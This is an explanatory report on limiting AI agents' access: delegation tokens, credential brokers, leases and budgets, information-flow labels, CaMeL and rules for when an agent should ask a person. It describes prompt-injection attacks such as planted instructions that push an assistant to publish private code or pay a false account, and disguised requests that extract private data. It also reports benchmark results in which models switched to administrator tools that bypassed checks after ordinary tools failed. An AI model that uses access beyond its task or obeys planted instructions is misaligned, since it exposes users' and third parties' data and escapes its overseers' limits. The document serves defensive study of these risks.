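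*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a service to verify that a particular user gave a particular agent the authority to act for them. The design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, and uses three tokens. The first identifies the user, as in an ordinary web login. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The third is a delegation token, in which the user authorises that agent to act on their behalf. It refers to the other two tokens, states when it expires or how to check whether the user has revoked it, and carries the user's digital signature.

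In one example, a doctor's assistant logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats it as a doctor and gives it every patient record, including a video it cannot process because it works only with text. The assistant recommends a diagnosis anyway, with a standard caveat that the doctor overlooks. If the assistant's token had listed this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

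The delegation token makes the access a user grants easier to verify, but doesn't necessarily narrow it. Scope limits are optional in this design, so a user can sign a valid token that allows far more access than the task needs.

### Short-lived tokens and brokers

In the GitHub example, a token that could only read the one repository would have prevented the attack. GitHub can also issue tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. For the refund job, such a token could allow writing only in the refund repository. If it leaked into a log, it would be useless by the next day. An hour is still enough time to delete a repository's contents, so expiry mainly protects against later misuse.

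Narrow tokens also need frequent replacement. The developer's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that might involve another repository. A developer who has to create a new token each time will be tempted to create one broad token and keep it.

A credential broker can limit an assistant's access. This separate program holds the lasting secret, such as a password or a long-lived token. When the assistant proposes an action, the broker checks it against the permissions granted for the task. It either issues a narrow, temporary credential or carries out the action itself and returns the result. The lasting secret never enters the model's context, so a planted instruction cannot make the model reveal it. The instruction can still lead the model to request something harmful that those permissions allow, so the broker needs good rules too.

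*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict version of this approach that their company, ChainIT, made for payments. An agent receives a session credential that lets it gather information and propose a payment, but payment systems must refuse to pay on that credential. If the proposal passes the checks, the control software reserves the amount from the available budget and issues a second credential, which works once, for that exact payment. Changing the recipient or the amount makes it invalid.

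In a proposal to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Project Navi described a similar separation for coding agents, which would put the untrusted agent, the broker and the program that runs privileged commands in three isolated containers. Commercial products have followed the same idea. Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization*, a directory updated in November 2026, lists 16 tools for managing agents' identities and access, but includes little information about how well they work. One of them, Aembit, keeps the credentials for other services out of the agent. Since October, it has also given employees' personal agents their own identities, which are tied to the employee and can be revoked separately.

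### Handing work to another assistant

An assistant may pass part of its job to a second assistant, which may pass part of that to a third. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes that each hand-off narrow the authority, a property called attenuation. If the user grants permissions G₀, the first assistant passes on G₁, and the second passes on G₂, then attenuation requires that G₂ ⊆ G₁ ⊆ G₀. The refund assistant could let a helper run the refund tests but not edit the code. It could not give the helper the payment logs, because it has no access to them.

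Ordinary OAuth tokens handle chains of delegation between agents poorly. OAuth's designers had simpler cases in mind, such as a calendar service that reads a user's flight bookings from an airline. Ibrahim and Li explain that when a coding agent asks a ticketing agent to do something on a developer's behalf, the system needs several tokens nested inside one another. The tokens' contents stay fixed after issue, even if circumstances change.

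Ibrahim and Li record each delegation as a link between a user and an agent, or between two agents, and check the links whenever an agent requests access. A link can carry conditions, such as expiring in ten seconds or applying only inside the company's network. The method also keeps the company's existing access rules, so an employee's assistant can inherit access to certain documents without anyone rewriting the rules for those documents. Ibrahim and Li support the method with proofs and with speed tests on large synthetic sets of rules, but these don't show how well it would work in a company.

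Attenuation limits each helper separately, so it does not prevent the duplicate purchases described earlier. It also does not restrict a helper that has a broad credential from another source. Surapani and colleagues say that a person should be able to trace every consequential action to whoever authorised it, confirm that it stayed within the authority delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

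### OAuth, the Model Context Protocol and NIST

Many assistants connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling them. One study that Surapani and colleagues cite counted 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and the assistant's harness connects to it through a client.

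The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in its version of 28 July 2026, makes authorisation optional. Servers that clients reach over the web should use a subset of OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft. The client must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other. If everyone follows the rules, a token stolen from one server won't work at another. Servers that run on the user's machine usually fall outside these rules and take their credentials from the machine's environment. If that environment contains the broad GitHub token, the protocol does not limit what the token can access.

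Since November 2025, MCP has also let an assistant start with limited access and request more when it needs it (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Suppose an assistant has permission only to read files and tries to save one. The server rejects the request and specifies the missing scope. The client then requests a new token, the user authorises it if necessary, and the client tries again. Each new request includes the earlier scopes so that the assistant doesn't lose permissions it still needs. This is convenient, but over a long job the assistant can accumulate permissions that it needed only once.

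Long jobs also make it harder to limit access with expiry times. The Agentic AI Foundation expects agents to keep working long after the user's first request and considers refresh tokens an important tool for this. A refresh token lets a program obtain new access tokens without asking the user again, so an assistant whose access token lasts an hour may keep its access much longer.

NIST is working on how to apply these standards to agents. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible demonstration project that would use commercially available technology and lead to a practical guide. The project would cover agents inside an organisation, where administrators have more control, but not unknown agents from outside. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's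 conference session notice, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which describes the project as still planned.

In August, NIST published *Back to the Future*, in which Fisher (2026) argued that agents need a strong identity foundation. Drawing on the public comments, NIST described many of the difficulties as ones that identity systems have had for decades. Captain Compliance's *NIST’s Warning on Agentic AI* summarises them as shared credentials, tokens that never change, roles with too much access, and too many approval requests. NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse in September, and Booth (2026) continued the series on agents in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

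In August, US official Doug Cossa said the federal government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Choosing a stronger tool than the task needs

Narrow access would matter less if models reliably chose the least powerful tool that could do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026), mentioned earlier, tested eleven models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, and then human reviewers, checked that any of the six could complete the task alone. GPT-5.2 was also one of the eleven models tested.

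The lower-privilege tools always failed on first use with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but worked on a second try. The more powerful tools worked immediately. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if a model used a powerful tool while a lower-privilege one remained untried. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool was briefly unavailable, so the model switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the usual checks, although two other ordinary tools were available.

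Six models made over-privileged choices in more than 30% of scenarios, including Qwen3-8B, a small model, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10%. On coding tasks alone, rates ranged from 6.0% for Claude to 65.7% for Qwen3-8B.

GPT-5.2 chose powerful tools more often after ordinary ones failed. It chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Every ordinary tool in the test failed at first, so these rates probably overstate the problem where tools are reliable. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. Still, coding assistants often run into temporary errors, and a failed connection is a poor reason to use administrator access.

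Yang and colleagues instructed three small Qwen models to prefer the least privileged tool and to retry at the same privilege level before moving to a higher one. The instruction reduced over-privileged choices, but it was less effective after the ordinary tools had failed, which is a serious weakness because that is when it was most needed.

Training worked better. The researchers first trained the models on 1,994 examples of careful tool use, then let them practise with a reward system in which they scored highest for finishing with ordinary tools and lost points for using a powerful one too early. The rate fell to 27.02% for Qwen3-8B, 39.71% for Qwen3-4B and 18.93% for a version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason at length. Scores on general tests changed little. However, the tools in the practice environment failed once and then worked, exactly as they did in the test, so the models may have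 learned that pattern more than general restraint.

General safety training did not reliably stop agents from choosing tools with more access than a task needed. In a separate experiment, a method for teaching agents to refuse harmful requests cut Qwen2.5-7B's harm score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Refusing harmful requests and using only the access a legitimate task needs seem to be different skills.

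The best of the trained models still chose a more powerful tool than the task needed in nearly a fifth of the scenarios. Withholding the tool is more reliable, if someone can tell in advance that the task won't require it.

### Elastic least privilege

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes a system for cases where nobody can tell in advance what access a task will need. The assistant always holds a small *baseline* of access. The assistant's owner sets an *envelope*, the most access it can acquire without a change of policy. Within the envelope, the assistant can ask for more access, and a separate program called the issuer decides whether to grant it. The issuer grants extra access as a *lease*, which ends automatically unless the assistant gives it up sooner.

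Every lease draws on a *budget* that refills over time. If the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws all the extra access. The organisation's security staff also set a *ceiling*, which forbids certain operations or combinations however much budget remains. In the paper's example, one session cannot combine untrusted input, private data and a channel to the outside.

The price of access depends on its power and on how close the session is to the ceiling. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the rule is:

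cost per minute = (sum of the weights) × 1 / (1 − proximity)

Proximity is the share of a forbidden combination that the session has already accumulated. The multiplier is 1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties and 1 / (1 − 2/3) = 3 when it has two. A third would make the multiplier infinite, so the issuer refuses the request that would add it. The session keeps its properties even after the assistant gives up the access, because private data may remain in the model's context.

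Suppose the assistant has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Its baseline lets it read public issues, which anyone can write, so the session begins with untrusted input and a multiplier of 1.5. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units per minute. Writing to a public repository opens a channel to the outside and raises the multiplier to 3, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units per minute. Administrative access would add 9 × 3 = 27 units per minute, but the ceiling in this example excludes it.

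A careful assistant reads for six minutes to find the fault, spending 9 units. It then requests write access, and the surcharge brings the rate to 14 units per minute, so six minutes of repair use 84. It returns both leases after spending 93 units in total. Requesting read and write access for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. The budget in the example holds 600 units and gains 5 per minute, so either plan fits the budget, but the first holds write access for less than a third of the time.

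The same rules also limit an attack. In the second example, a planted instruction tells the assistant to collect private code and publish it. The assistant leases read access to one private repository after another, and the price rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute. Its budget does not cover the ninth lease. The issuer combines the remaining requests into one question for the owner, who sees a request for 22 private repositories during a job meant only to summarise issues. The ceiling prevents publication throughout. However, the assistant has by then had access to eight private repositories, and the paper acknowledges that a disclosure can happen in seconds. Budgets limit the amount and duration of an assistant's access, but not the harm it can do with that access.

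The issuer enforces the budget and the ceiling even if the prices don't affect the model's behavior. This protection depends on the issuer controlling every credential. If a tool keeps its own token, the assistant can use access that the issuer doesn't count. An attacker could also exhaust the budget to stop legitimate work.

This proposal is untested in deployment. The weights are arbitrary, the figures come from a short illustrative simulation, and nobody knows whether a model would choose lower-priced access when it sees the prices. The paper suggests comparing four conditions: no information, an instruction to prefer less privilege, visible prices, and visible prices with an enforced budget. Yang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that information alone would be enough, at least for small models when their tools fail.

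### When nobody knows what the task needs

In their questions for the public, Booth and colleagues asked how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. Just-in-time access removes part of the difficulty by granting access when the work reaches the step that requires it, so nobody has to predict each request at the start. The refund assistant can start by reading the code and request write access once it has found the likely cause. If test data isn't enough, it can ask to read the payment log for that one order for twenty minutes.

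But someone still has to judge whether the request is justified. The assistant's own explanation is weak evidence, because a planted instruction may have shaped it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* recommends basing the explanation on the issuer's records, such as the task, the permissions requested and the properties of the session. These records would show the owner that a request is unusual for the task, but not whether the assistant needs the access.

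Approving requests in advance avoids the wait but brings back some of the guesswork, because the owner of an envelope has to decide what the assistant could ever reasonably need. That is easier than predicting the needs of a particular task, but a generous envelope leaves more room for misuse. The system can help to correct the guess by suggesting additions to the baseline when an assistant requests the same access in most of its tasks, and removals when access goes unused. Owners would have to review these suggestions carefully, because a series of sensible additions can eventually recreate the broad token.

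For the refund job, a lease can limit the assistant's access to one order for twenty minutes. Whoever is responsible for the payment logs must still decide whether a voucher complaint justifies opening them.

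## Keeping sensitive data within its boundaries

The developer's permission to read the customer's ticket does not necessarily mean the assistant may put the customer's address into a message, a test file or a request to another company's server. According to Zhou and Zhang, access to a document need not include authority to transmit it, and sending text to a hosted service, even just for processing, is a disclosure. Ordinary access control determines who can open the ticket, but not where its text goes once it is in the model's context.

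The person most at risk from an assistant may never use it. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants built around a single user. Other people can become involved when their information enters the assistant's context through somebody else's files. The shop's customer, who only wrote in about a refund, is in this position.

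### Where the customer's details go

When the assistant opens the ticket, the whole text, including the customer's personal details, enters the model's context. If the model runs on another company's servers, those details leave the shop's systems before the assistant writes anything.

The assistant may then search for similar complaints. If the developer can read every support ticket, the search can bring other customers' details into the context too. To reproduce the fault, the assistant might copy the whole order into a test, where anyone who can read the repository can read the address. The refund rule would allow the copy because the test is in the refund folder.

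If the harness keeps a memory between sessions, a note about a customer's order could turn up months later in unrelated work. A draft reply could include a detail from another customer's ticket. The logs may also keep a copy of all this data, which is a separate privacy risk.

### Applying permissions to search

Assistants often find documents through an index. To build it, software splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then converts the user's question into an embedding and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The company can apply its access rules before this search, after it, or in the model's instructions.

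If the software filters before the search, it looks only at passages the user may read, so forbidden ones can't affect the results. But the index needs its own copy of every document's permissions, and that copy can be out of date. If the developer loses access to a folder in the morning and the index updates overnight, the developer's searches that afternoon will still return the folder's contents.

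Filtering after the search lets the software check each result against the current permissions before passing it to the model, but it can miss useful passages. If the search returns the ten closest passages and the developer may read only two of them, the assistant has only those two to work with, even if the next ten were all permitted and useful. A system can combine the methods by filtering before the search and then rechecking the few passages it finds.

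Either filter also needs the right set of permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, runs every prompt with the permissions of the user who submitted it. This keeps Copilot from showing people documents they could not open themselves. The user's full permissions would be too broad for the refund job, so the filter should use the permissions in the task's grant.

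The third option is to give the model everything and tell it what not to reveal. This is the easiest to build and by far the weakest. As with tool calls, an instruction makes a breach less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) identifies a deeper problem, which is that the model decides what is private by reading a conversation that the person seeking the information helps to write. If a request doesn't look like a request for private information, the model may never apply its privacy instructions.

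### How much assistants disclose

Shim and colleagues tested a detailed instruction that told the model to verify who was asking and get the data owner's consent. An earlier project had developed the instruction by automated search against increasingly persuasive requests. The assistant disclosed 1.9–3.0% of the sensitive items in response to those requests, but 43.8–75.6% under three new approaches that disguised or split up the request without planting hidden commands.

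Their own system, FLOWSEAL, decides outside the conversation whether data can be shared. Sensitive records carry labels that identify their owner, and software outside the model checks every call that would write or share something. A language model still judges whether the output would reveal a protected record, but it doesn't see the conversation, so the requester's framing can't influence it. Disclosure stayed between 0% and 3.3% across the tests. With FLOWSEAL, the assistant completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% with the best of the other defences. In a test on live Gmail and Notion services, one approach obtained 34.7% of the items when the assistant used another defence and none when it used FLOWSEAL. The system isn't designed to stop prompt injection, which needs other protection.

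Those figures measure how well assistants resist someone trying to get the data. Assistants also overshare during routine work, and Shim and colleagues list several benchmarks for this. AgentDAM tests whether an assistant working on websites uses only the data its task needs. CIMemories tests whether it reuses stored memories in the wrong context, and SPILLAGE covers facts that an assistant reveals through its clicks and scrolling. PrivacyLens found a gap between recognising a privacy norm and following it. Privacy reminders in the prompt reduced inappropriate disclosure but did not eliminate it, even in frontier models.

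### The Copilot email fault

Software outside the model can fail too. Microsoft lets a company label its emails and documents and set a rule that keeps items with certain labels out of Copilot's answers. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of such a rule that used a confidential message about an invented project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

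In early 2026, the rule stopped working for emails in Sent Items and Drafts. In an advisory of 3 February, quoted by Office 365 IT Pros, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up these messages despite their confidential labels. Microsoft dated the problem to 21 January. Office 365 IT Pros gives that as the day customers first reported it, while The Stack found it unclear whether the date marked the first reports or the update that caused the fault. Microsoft's alerts show that it found the cause and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem, but it was still monitoring the rollout on 19 February. Public copies of the incident feed do not give the number of customers or emails affected, according to TechInformed.

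Microsoft said in a statement included in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* that Copilot could return content from confidential emails that the user had written. It said that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, and that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". By this account, the fault did not show one employee's mail to another. But the rule was meant to limit what Copilot could process, whoever was asking, and it failed to do so in those two folders. Microsoft acknowledged that this was not how Copilot should behave.

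The rule also has gaps when it works as designed. According to Microsoft's documentation, an excluded item may still appear among an answer's citations. The rule does not cover calendar invitations, and the related check for sensitive data in prompts does not scan files that users upload with their prompts. Policy changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

### Copies that outlast the permission

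If the support manager removes the developer's access to the ticket after the repair, the developer can no longer open it. But the assistant's memory may still hold a summary, a cache may hold the search results, and the test file may hold the address. The index may also keep the ticket's embedding, a list of numbers from which software can sometimes reconstruct much of the original text. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking access can block future reads, but information already in storage needs its own controls. Neither measure can take back information that someone has already received.

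A system can store each copy with a link to its source and check the source's permissions before each time the assistant uses the copy. If the permission is gone, the system withholds or deletes the copy. The restrictions must stay attached in storage, which is harder than it sounds. Even within Microsoft's products, the label on Copilot's output depends on the application. Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* explains that generated text in Word and Excel takes the file's existing label, while Outlook users can choose a label when they send a message.

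*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) keeps labels on the results an assistant saves between requests. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant on Monday to save the details of an invoice, and on Tuesday to pay it. An attacker has put a false account number in the invoice. SPA labels the number as untrusted when storing it, and the label is still attached when the number is used for Tuesday's payment. The model that plans the payment receives only a description of the saved invoice, so it can't follow any instructions hidden inside. For coding assistants, *Flowsh* (2026) stores labels with the files themselves, so the labels persist across sessions and computer restarts.

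### Giving the model less

Details that never enter the model's context can't turn up in its drafts or memories. Data minimisation means giving the assistant only the data its task needs, and redaction means removing or masking parts of a text. For the refund job, software could reduce the ticket to this:

```
customer:         CUSTOMER_1
items:            $50, $30, $20
voucher:          $20 off the order
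returned:         the $30 item
refund reported:  $10
```

The assistant can reproduce the fault from these figures. If it also drafts a reply, the harness can replace the placeholder with the real email address when the message goes out.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called AgentSandbox that limits the data shared for each task. A permanent assistant keeps the user's profile but never deals with outside services. A data minimiser selects the fields a task needs and passes them to a temporary assistant, which exists only for that task. If an attacker takes over the temporary assistant, it can disclose only what it received, and any planted instructions disappear when the task ends. The minimiser learns from the results of past tasks and can make mistakes, so a separate filter with fixed rules checks everything that goes in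 or out.

Redaction works well on separate fields and fixed formats such as card numbers. It is less reliable on free text, where a customer may mention a street in a complaint or describe an order so unusual that it identifies them. Removing too much can also hide details the assistant needs. If the refund fault affects only orders to one country, the assistant needs the country but not the street, and nobody may know this until the investigation is under way. As with permissions, it makes sense to start with few fields and let the assistant ask for more.

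### Labels that restrict where data can go

When a task needs sensitive data, information-flow control lets the assistant use it while software tracks where it may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to each value. One lists the value's permitted readers, and the other marks its source as trusted or untrusted. When the assistant combines two values, only readers permitted to see both may see the result.

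Suppose the developer, the refunds manager and the support team may read the ticket, while the developer, the refunds manager and the finance team may read the voucher accounts. The permitted readers of a summary based on both are:

{developer, manager, support} ∩ {developer, manager, finance} = {developer, manager}

Before the assistant sends the summary, ordinary code checks that every recipient is on that list. The code allows a message to the refunds manager but blocks a post in the support team's chat.

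A model's answer could depend on anything in its context, so a cautious system applies the restrictions on all of that material to everything the model writes. Restrictions therefore accumulate, a problem security engineers call label creep. For example, once a confidential ticket is in the context, even the sentence "the tests pass" is treated as confidential.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep in tasks of 20 tool calls divided among five assistants. They measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after an assistant had been exposed to it. When four of the tools were sensitive, sending everything through a central coordinator raised that share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links between the assistants. Confining the sensitive tools to a few assistants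 lowered it. But no arrangement could reliably prevent label creep, so somebody still has to decide when to lift a restriction (declassification). The simulation involved no language models, so its figures are useful for comparing designs but don't predict how much work a real system would block.

FIDES limits label creep by storing sensitive results in variables, which the main model can pass to a tool without reading them. If the main model needs a fact from a variable, a separate model with no tools can read it and return a short answer, such as yes or no. A one-word answer can't contain an address or a planted instruction, so a policy may allow it. But in a case Zhou and Zhang describe, the question is whether a draft has approval for external release, and a yes can lead the system to send confidential data outside the company. The system must therefore check that the source of the answer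 has authority to approve the release.

FIDES controls only direct flows of data. If an assistant opens a fraud case whenever a private record contains a disputed payment, anyone who sees the case can guess that the record contains one. Costa and colleagues accept this limitation because blocking such inferences would prevent too much ordinary work.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates decisions from data more fully. One language model plans the work and sees only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions. A second, quarantined model reads the data but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that every value also carries a record of its sources and permitted readers.

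Suppose the developer asks the assistant to send the refunds manager the facts of the complaint. The planning model writes a short program, roughly like this:

```
ticket = read_ticket(4127)
facts  = quarantined_model("List the prices, voucher and refund", ticket)
send_message("refunds manager", facts)
```

Ordinary software called an interpreter then runs the program. It fetches the ticket and records that the text came from a customer and who may read it. The quarantined model extracts the facts, and the interpreter gives them the same restrictions as the ticket. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs a policy that checks whether the refunds manager may read it.

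If the ticket contains a planted instruction to send the data elsewhere, the planning model never receives that instruction and the quarantined model cannot send anything. The instruction could still make the quarantined model output a false price, so the manager should not treat the message as verified.

This protection makes tasks harder to complete because the planning model must write the program before it has seen any data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 112 professional tasks in which one assistant delegates work to four specialists. CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers did not turn on any policies about who may read what, so the loss came from separating planning from data, and enforcing such policies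 could increase it.

The loss of legitimate work could be much greater for the refund job. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports a benchmark on which CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but preserved only 31.0% of legitimate work, and none on GitHub tasks. The planning model could not turn those tasks into a complete program in advance. Debugging has the same problem because its later steps depend on the earlier ones.

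Girrens and Wang found a similar drop in task success in SPA, which also makes the whole plan first. Turning on the label checks cut success from 53.0% to 29.0%, and from 62.5% to 35.3% on tasks that ran over several requests. Most of the loss came from the rule that untrusted information must not influence consequential actions. That rule stops attacks, but a lot of ordinary work depends on information from outsiders. For example, a repair to the refund code has to take some account of what the customer wrote.

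CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when assistants hand work to each other. One assistant may include untrusted text in its request to another, which then treats the text as an instruction from its user. In tests with planted instructions, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each assistant used it separately. No attack succeeded once the assistants passed instructions and data through separate channels. This change lowered task success on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

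### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

A simpler rule is based only on what an assistant can do in one session. In 2025, the software developer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The GitHub attack described earlier depended on all three, so removing any one would have stopped it. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published later that year, limits an unsupervised assistant to at most two of the three. Meta broadened the third to include changing things as well as communicating externally.

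The refund ticket supplies two of the trifecta's three parts, because an outsider wrote it and it contains private details. To avoid the third, the assistant must have no outside channel, so it can't access the web or post in public repositories, and it can message only the developer and the refunds manager. Under Meta's version, editing the code also counts as the third part, so a person would need to supervise the job.

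A company can remove the untrusted content instead. A Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft Purview* describes an optional control that keeps emails from external or untrusted domains out of Copilot's source material. With this control on, Copilot can no longer summarise a customer's emailed complaint. But the risk to internal data is real. Fortune (2025) reported in June that a flaw called EchoLeak could have exposed emails, spreadsheets and chats through Copilot. Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected.

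An assistant with only two of the three can still cause harm. With private data and an email tool, it can send the wrong attachment even when no attacker is involved. With untrusted content and permission to change files, it can do damage even if nothing private is involved. Outside channels are also easy to miss. A web search sends its query to another company, which is why Microsoft offers a setting that blocks Copilot's web searches when a prompt contains sensitive data such as a card number. Memory can also carry private data or a planted instruction from one session into another that seemed to have only two of the three.

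Some jobs need all three, such as answering customers' emails using their account records. For these jobs, Meta's rule relies on human approval or another dependable check. A person who approves each reply has to notice when one contains something it shouldn't.

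## Recognising when to stop and ask a person

The assistant has to notice as it works that the shop's files don't cover how to split a voucher, because no rule in the harness can detect that gap. It then has to conclude that more reading won't fill the gap, and ask the refunds manager before it writes code based on an assumed answer.

### Three reasons to halt

An assistant should stop when an action is outside its permissions. In the refund job, for example, it isn't allowed to open the payment logs, even if it is certain they would confirm the cause.

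An assistant should also stop and ask when it lacks a fact that only a person has, unless a guess is safe enough. For example, the refunds team may have always split vouchers in proportion to price without documenting the rule. Whether a guess is safe enough depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do.

Some decisions belong to a person, however confident the assistant is. If a shop has no voucher rule, its refunds manager has to make one. An assistant that could predict the manager's choice 99 times in 100 would still have no authority to make it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that software can take over routine checking, but that people or institutions must authorise the goals and standards it applies. One of their examples is Air Canada, whose chatbot told a passenger they could claim a discounted fare after the trip,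 which the airline did not allow. A tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

The shop's files look the same whether the voucher rule is unwritten or doesn't exist. Li and colleagues prove more generally that if two situations leave identical records, no monitor that reads only those records can classify both correctly. So the assistant should ask the manager what the rule is, or for a decision if there isn't one.

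The reason an assistant stops also determines what reply will help. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests models on 156 short scenarios and treats asking for permission and asking for a missing fact as different responses. "Yes" fully answers "May I permanently delete this file?" but is useless if the assistant asks which of two files the user means. A plain "yes" resolved 97.5% of simple permission questions but was far less reliable when a question mixed permission with something else.

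Shahid, Suttie and Black's *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a draft standard for recording joint work by people and agents, requires systems to distinguish a principled "I should not decide this" from silence, a timeout, a failure or a low-confidence answer. Without that distinction, a manager who finds an unfinished task can't tell whether to restart it or make a decision.

### The ask-or-act rule

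For a missing fact, a short calculation shows when a question is worth the interruption. Let p be the chance that the assistant's best guess is right, G the gain from a right result, L the loss from a wrong one, and c the cost of asking, including the wait. Suppose also that the person's answer is correct and leads to the right result. The expected values are then:

acting on the guess = pG − (1 − p)L

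asking first = G − c

Asking is better when G − c is greater than pG − (1 − p)L. Rearranging gives:

(1 − p)(G + L) > c

The left side is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the sum of the gain missed and the loss suffered. Equivalently, the rule is to ask whenever p is below 1 − c/(G + L).

Suppose an assistant is about to pay several hundred corrected refunds, and the shop can't recover the money if the amounts are wrong. With G = 10, L = 90 and c = 5, the threshold is 1 − 5/100, so the assistant should ask if it is less than 95% sure. If it is only drafting a change that the developer can discard, L might be 10, which lowers the threshold to 1 − 5/20, or 75%. An assistant that is 85% sure should ask before paying the refunds but can go ahead with the draft.

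Pochampally found that models already respond to reversibility, though to very different degrees. Making an action irreversible reduced how often they chose to act by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, and raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. These figures are rough because about half of the underlying scenario pairs also differed in some other way.

The rule works only if the assistant estimates p well. Suppose it is 97% sure about the irreversible payments, but guesses like this are right only 70% of the time. It acts, and the expected result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 90 = −20, which is 25 worse than the 5 it would have got by asking. If it is instead 70% sure when such guesses are right 97% of the time, it asks and gets 5, which is only 2 less than the expected result of acting. When errors are very harmful, overconfidence does much more damage than excessive caution.

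*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a model that hands difficult work to a stronger model instead of a person. It proves a bound that ties the method's success to calibration, and in its simulations the method fails when the model's beliefs are badly calibrated. It is still unclear whether current models' uncertainty signals are good enough for this purpose.

Scheduled stops depend less on the assistant's confidence at any given moment. Li and colleagues calculate how far apart checks can be if each unit of work, such as one cycle of editing and testing, has a probability of at least p of being correct when all earlier units were correct. The chance that n units in a row are all correct is then at least pⁿ. If p is 0.95 and the organisation wants at least an even chance that a stretch of work contains no errors, it can allow 13 units between checks, since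 0.95¹³ is about 0.51. Li and colleagues also put a check before any irreversible action. The organisation still has to estimate p, but it can do so from past tasks.

### When several assistants need the same person

The burden of asking a person grows when other assistants are waiting for the same person, but the simple rule treats it as fixed. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) describe two coding agents that stop at the same time to wait for answers from one developer. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, and the other needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

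In Wang and colleagues' mathematical model, an assistant that is missing a fact can search the records for it, ask a person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. After asking, the assistant can keep searching and withdraw its question if it finds the answer.

Each failed search makes the next one less promising, because it suggests that the fact isn't in the records. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the fact, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. How long to keep searching depends on how disruptive it would be to interrupt the person. In one of the paper's examples, each period of delay carries a penalty of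 1. An assistant with no other work should then ask immediately if the penalty for interrupting is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three if it is 8.

Having other work to do can be a reason to ask sooner. An assistant with nothing else to do may as well search before it interrupts anyone. One that still has code to write can ask now and write while it waits, whereas searching would delay the code. In another example, adding one unit of other work raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%, and asking more often was the best policy. An assistant that asks more questions is therefore not necessarily worse.

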